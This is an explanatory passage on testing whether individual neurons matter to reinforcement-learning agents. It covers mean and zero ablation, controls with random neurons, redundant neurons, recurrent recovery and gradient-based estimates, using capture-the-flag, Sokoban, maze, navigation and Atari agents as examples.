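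The mean activation of a good flag neuron can be close to its "no flag" value. The invented neuron 17 has an activation of about 0.8 on the 20% of steps when a teammate holds the flag and −0.1 on the rest, so its mean is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.08. Fixing it there is almost the same as setting it to "no flag" throughout, so any effect should appear mainly on the steps when a teammate holds the flag.

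The usual alternative to fixing a neuron at its mean is fixing it at zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) tried both on image networks and used zero because fixing units at their mean did more damage. Those units passed through a ReLU, which outputs zero whenever a unit's pattern is absent, so the rest of the network had often received that value. An LSTM neuron may rarely be near zero, so it is worth marking the chosen constant on the neuron's histogram.

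In a standard LSTM, fixing a neuron's output before it reaches the action layers and the next step blocks all of the neuron's influence. A milder intervention removes only its memory. Taufeeque and colleagues did this in their Sokoban network by setting a channel's previous value to zero and letting the network recompute the channel from the observation and the other channels. Applying this to the 59 channels that seemed to hold the plan cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The same edit would help test a flag neuron, because one that only follows the icon on the screen would recover its value immediately.

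Setting the neuron to a chosen value is a stricter test, since it predicts what the agent should do and not merely that something will go wrong. For a given game state, the effect is

P(escort | neuron set to 0.8) − P(escort | neuron set to −0.1)

averaged over many saved states. If the agent uses the neuron as a flag signal, the difference should be clearly positive.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, ran this kind of test on an agent trained to find cheese in mazes. Eleven of the 128 channels in one layer seemed to track where the cheese was, so the researchers replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The agent's most likely action at a key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% serves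 as a control for effects of the swap that are unrelated to the cheese's location.

They could also redirect the agent by setting one of 32,768 activations to +5.5. They had tuned that value by hand on one maze, so the result shows that the activation can steer the agent but not how much it does so at ordinary values. Moving the real cheese still worked better than editing all eleven channels, which suggests that the network had other ways of tracking the cheese.

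*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests its explanations by altering state variables, such as a lander's position, rather than the neuron itself. Many neurons respond to such a change at once, so this test can't isolate the effect of one.

### Random neurons and specific behaviours

Removing any neuron may do some harm, so the effect of removing the flag neuron should be compared with the effect of removing other neurons. Both removals should involve the same number of neurons and change them by the same amount. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues had compared clearing 59 plan channels with clearing 37 others, so they also cleared random sets of 37 plan channels. The solve rate still fell by 41.3%, so the larger number of channels explains only part of the gap.

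Removing a random neuron is a weak control when most of the layer is inactive. If only three of a layer's 64 neurons are ever active, a random choice will land on an inactive one 95% of the time, and removing it will do nothing. It is fairer to draw from neurons whose activations vary about as much as the flag neuron's. The comparison also needs several draws. Bush and colleagues reported a 27.8% success rate for random directions in their Sokoban agent, averaged over five attempts with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points. A single random direction could have made the baseline look either negligible or very strong.

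The choice of which behaviour to measure matters at least as much. The capture-the-flag agent won nearly every match against Bot 3, so it could play noticeably worse and still win. When a teammate holds the opponents' flag, the flag is no longer at the opponents' base, but an agent that has lost this information might run there anyway. Counting those wasted trips would be a much more sensitive test of the teammate neuron than counting wins.

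A behaviour that the feature should not govern makes a good control. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) uses this kind of control with a network that solves Sudoku. On 1,000 boards where two cells each have only one possible digit, the paper fixes the neurons associated with one cell at their mean activations. The probability of that cell's correct digit falls by 0.59, while the score for the other cell's digit barely changes. In capture the flag, fixing the teammate neuron should affect escorting but leave the agent's response to losing its own flag mostly unchanged.

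Including moments when a feature shouldn't affect the agent's action can lower the success rate of an intervention test. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the values of the channels for the direction of a box, the agent's next action changed as intended in 86.3% of attempts. Editing the channels for the agent's own path worked in only 53.2%, because these channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers hadn't filtered out the other moments. Edits based on linear probes for the agent's path worked in 20.7% of attempts, which the researchers attribute to probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

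### iSEE and the units that tracked distance

In 2022, Dwivedi and colleagues applied much of this procedure to recurrent navigation agents, using a system they called iSEE. Some agents had to find an object, such as a bowl, in simulated rooms, and others had to reach a given point. Each had a gated recurrent unit with 512 hidden units. Four of the models were trained, and four had random weights in their recurrent layers. All eight followed the same human-chosen routes, so the recordings couldn't differ because of where the agents went.

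Instead of stumps, they fitted gradient-boosted trees, which add together many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The trees had a depth of ten and used all 512 units. To find which units a fitted model relied on, the researchers used SHAP, a method that starts with no units and adds them one at a time:

importance of unit i = average of (prediction with i added − prediction before adding i)

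A unit's SHAP value is the average change in the trees' prediction when that unit is added, taken over every order in which the units could be added. Dwivedi and colleagues averaged the absolute SHAP value of each unit over the recording and ranked the units by the result. SHAP measures a unit's importance to the trees, which may differ from its importance to the agent, and they noted that it doesn't imply causality. They therefore fixed the top units at their mean activations and let the agents navigate again.

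Removing ten units related to the target's visibility sharply reduced the better object-finding agent's path efficiency, while removing 50 random units had little effect. Path efficiency was measured by SPL, which is zero for a failed episode and, for a successful one, the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. A random set of 50 contains, on average, one of the ten visibility units, so this comparison also suggests that the agent could cope with losing any one of them.

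Removing the units that tracked whether the way ahead was clear reduced path efficiency, though less than removing the target units did, but the agent found its object more often. The researchers suggest that it explored more. Both measures were needed to see the full effect, since someone who looked only at the success rate might have concluded that these units were harmful.

A unit's label can mislead us about why the agent needs it. Removing 50 units that the trees used to predict the point-finding agent's distance from its starting point reduced its success rate almost to zero. But six of those units were also among the top 50 for predicting distance to the target, and removing only those six caused a drastic drop. The agent seems to have needed its distance to the target rather than its distance from the start.

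The unit ranked first for distance from the start was practically constant, with a standard deviation of about 0.00007. Fixing such a unit at its mean changes almost nothing. A stump search could also pick a nearly constant unit, so it helps to include each neuron's standard deviation in the ranked list.

Dwivedi and colleagues also removed units that weren't relevant to any concept the agents had learned:

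| Share of these units removed | Object-finding: success | Object-finding: SPL | Point-finding: success | Point-finding: SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0.227 | 87.9% | 0.714 |
| 25% | 44.5% | 0.225 | 86.5% | 0.659 |
| 50% | 41.9% | 0.204 | 57.8% | 0.314 |

They concluded that the agents probably relied on untested concepts. That is plausible, especially for the point-finding agent. However, fixing so many units at once could also disrupt the network generally. Comparing the results with those from fixing equally large random sets of units would help distinguish these explanations.

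### The third neuron in Pong

In Norton's July 2026 study, one of the Pong agents with frozen image layers had only three active neurons in its next layer, few enough to examine individually. For each neuron, Norton computed a Fisher ratio, which compares how much the neuron's average activation differs between actions with how much its activation varies within each action. He also measured how each neuron's activation correlated with the agent's value estimate, which is the agent's prediction of future reward.

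| Neuron | Fisher ratio for actions | Correlation with value |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 |

Neuron 54 barely separates the actions "up", "down" and "stay", so a stump search for any of them would probably miss it. Yet removing it cut the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4, on a scale from −21 to +21. Norton's explanation is that the neuron mainly carries information about value. A small network that used all three neurons predicted the value estimate with an R² of 0.993.

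This explains what neuron 54 tracks better than it explains the lost points. This kind of agent uses its value estimate during training, not to choose actions, so removing the neuron must have affected the layers that choose actions, which share it. The neuron may help to select actions in combination with the other two neurons, which a Fisher ratio for one neuron can't detect. Alternatively, Norton's usual method of setting neurons to zero may have given the next layer an input it had rarely received. Fixing neuron 54 at its mean would help to separate these explanations. The result comes from one training run, but it is still a clear example of a neuron that affects the score despite looking irrelevant to the agent's choices.

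Norton's agents for Freeway, a game about crossing a road, show the opposite. One had four active neurons and scored 22.0, and removing all four only lowered its score to 21.9. Another had five active neurons and scored 20.8, but fell to zero without them. The first agent didn't need its neurons because an agent can do fairly well at Freeway by always moving up, which requires no information from the screen. You could not tell which agent was doing this by counting active neurons.

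### Are selective neurons more important?

Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether selective neurons matter more than others, mostly using networks that classify images. Morcos and colleagues measured each unit's class selectivity with the formula

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its mean for all the others. They then removed units one at a time. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from removal was only 0.095. In one that classifies small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.

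Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15% for bedrooms and 23% for youth hostels. With 365 equally common classes, a drop of 23 percentage points in one class lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points.

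They confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it does predict the unit's largest effect on any single class. The largest of 365 per-class drops in accuracy will partly reflect chance, since each class had only 200 test images. But chance wouldn't explain why accuracy fell most for classes with beds in them. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found a similar pattern in an audio model, where removing class-specific neurons had a more targeted effect than removing the same number at random, and even improved recognition of country and pop music.

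Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected to relying on ablation at all. Removing a unit from a trained network shows what happens when that network loses it, but a network trained differently might never have needed it. They added a term to the training objective that penalised selectivity. In one network, this reduced selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only around 2%. Rewarding selectivity made networks perform worse. They also checked that the selectivity hadn't simply moved into combinations of units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) goes further and suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring for understanding how networks function.

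The training experiment is strong evidence that image classifiers don't need selective units. It doesn't show whether a network that has such units uses them, which is what someone with a flag neuron usually wants to know. The evidence on language models is mixed. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing other units, and another in which removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" from an LSTM had unclear effects.

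Timing and position in the network may account for some of the disagreement. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) followed a 50-layer image network through training. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell in the middle layers over the next few epochs. Removing selective units from these middle layers did more damage early in training than later, though removing random units was worse throughout. In the last group of layers, removing selective units was worse than removing random ones at every stage. Penalising selectivity from the start harmed the final network, but penalising it only from the fifth epoch had little effect.

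Ranadive and colleagues describe the selective units that remain in the earlier layers as a vestige of early training. This doesn't fit the capture-the-flag neurons well, since those became selective only after tens of thousands of matches. A flag's status also differs from an image class because it is one of many facts an agent needs to choose an action, rather than the answer the network has to give. Morcos and colleagues warned that they had tested class selectivity and that their results might not extend to other features. The bed unit is probably the closest comparison to a flag neuron, which is a reason to look for large effects in a few situations.

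### When the agent carries on as before

An agent may use a neuron and still play normally without it, because another neuron can do the same job. Suppose neurons 17 and 203 are both at 0.8 when a teammate holds the flag and −0.1 otherwise, and the agent escorts the teammate whenever their sum exceeds 0.5:

| Change | Sum when a teammate holds the flag | Sum when no teammate does | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
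| None | 1.60 | −0.20 | Escorts at the right times |
| Neuron 17 fixed at its mean, 0.08 | 0.88 | −0.02 | Unchanged |
| Both fixed at 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 | Never escorts |
| Neuron 17 set to 0.8 | 1.60 | 0.70 | Always escorts |

It is worth running both tests because fixing neuron 17 at its mean suggests that the agent doesn't use it, while setting it to 0.8 shows that the agent does. It also helps to remove the near-copies from the ranked list all at once, and then in pairs.

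*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a language-model unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing the unit's output changes the model's predictions negligibly, which the paper attributes to "redundancy, not irrelevance". It recommends removing the feature's whole direction from a layer, which affects every unit that carries the feature. This is the right test of whether the network uses the feature, but it can't show whether any particular unit is important. A claim about a flag neuron therefore still needs the single-neuron tests.

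A recurrent network can also undo the change. If a gated unit replaces 10% of its value at each step, only about a fifth of a one-off edit remains after 15 steps, or one second of capture the flag. Bush and colleagues repeated part of their edit at every step for the whole episode, which is safer here. The experimenter should also start fixing the neuron's value before the feature changes, because other neurons may have stored the information by the time a teammate has held the flag for a few seconds. Even then, the agent may recover the information from the icon on the screen or from its external memory.

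The effects of a one-off change don't always fade quickly, either. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) adds random noise once to the hidden states of trained agents. In two arcade-style games, Bossfight and Bigfish, the hidden state could wander for a long time before it approached a stable pattern again. A change in behaviour several seconds after an edit may therefore come from a general disturbance to the hidden state.

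### When the change itself causes the damage

If the agent does play worse, the network may just be unable to handle the new activation. Neuron 17's mean of 0.08 lies between its two clusters, so the neuron might almost never take that value in a real match. A value of 0.8 is normal on its own, but not while every other neuron indicates that the flag is at base. Copying the neuron's activation from a randomly chosen moment of real play keeps its values realistic, though it can still produce odd combinations with other neurons' activations. Another check is to vary the neuron's activation gradually from −0.1 to 0.8. If escorting increases steadily or switches on near the stump's threshold, the neuron is probably working as a flag signal. If play gets worse in both directions, the changes are more likely disrupting the network.

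*How Do You Act?* (2020) applies a similar idea to groups of units. It sets between 5% and 90% of a layer to zero and compares the damaged agent's actions and reward with the intact agent's. A curve of these differences against the fraction removed shows how much damage to expect from removing any group of a given size, which makes it easier to judge the effect of removing a selected group.

Once the agent takes a different action, the rest of the match changes. If it stops escorting, its teammate may lose the flag sooner, and the agent will then spend more time defending. An analysis of the whole match could wrongly link the neuron directly to defence. Researchers can avoid this error by starting both versions of the agent from the same saved moment, with the same recurrent state and random draws, and comparing the action probabilities at the first step. Continuing both runs for a few seconds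 can then show whether the changed probabilities produce a recognisable behaviour.

Measuring the effect on winning still requires full matches, but their results are noisy. With 100 matches per condition and a win rate of about 95%, the difference in win rate between two conditions has a standard error of roughly three percentage points. Choosing the behaviour before looking at the results is also important, because comparing many behaviours carries the same risk of chance findings as searching many neurons.

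### What gradients can add

Testing 512 neurons in thousands of game states takes a lot of computing, and gradients offer a shortcut. The saliency maps of the flag neurons used gradients to find which pixels affect a neuron. The same calculation can run from the neuron to the action and estimate the effect of changing it:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × ∂P(escort)/∂h

One backward pass through the network gives this derivative for every neuron, so it is a quick way to decide which neurons to test first. The derivative also reflects the neuron's effect on the action, which a map of pixels leaves out.

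The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and switching a flag neuron from "true" to "false" is a large one. Suppose the probability of escorting depends on neuron 17 as

P(escort) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(h − 0.35)))

At an activation of 0.8, the probability is 98.9% and the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.109. Based on that slope, lowering the activation to −0.1 should reduce the probability by about 10 percentage points, but it actually reduces it by 98. A neuron that works like a switch can therefore have a small gradient when it is firmly on or off. Averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations largely corrects the estimate, but requires more passes through the network.

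Gradients at a single step also miss anything the neuron does through memory. If neuron 17 affects the action two seconds later by changing the recurrent state, the researcher has to calculate gradients back through all 30 steps in between, and small approximation errors can build up. Bush and colleagues chose not to use saliency methods on their Sokoban agent because the results can depend on subjective interpretation. That problem is worst for pixel maps, which someone has to look at and describe. A predicted change in an action's probability is easier to check, because the researcher can set the neuron to the new value and see whether the probability changes by that amount.
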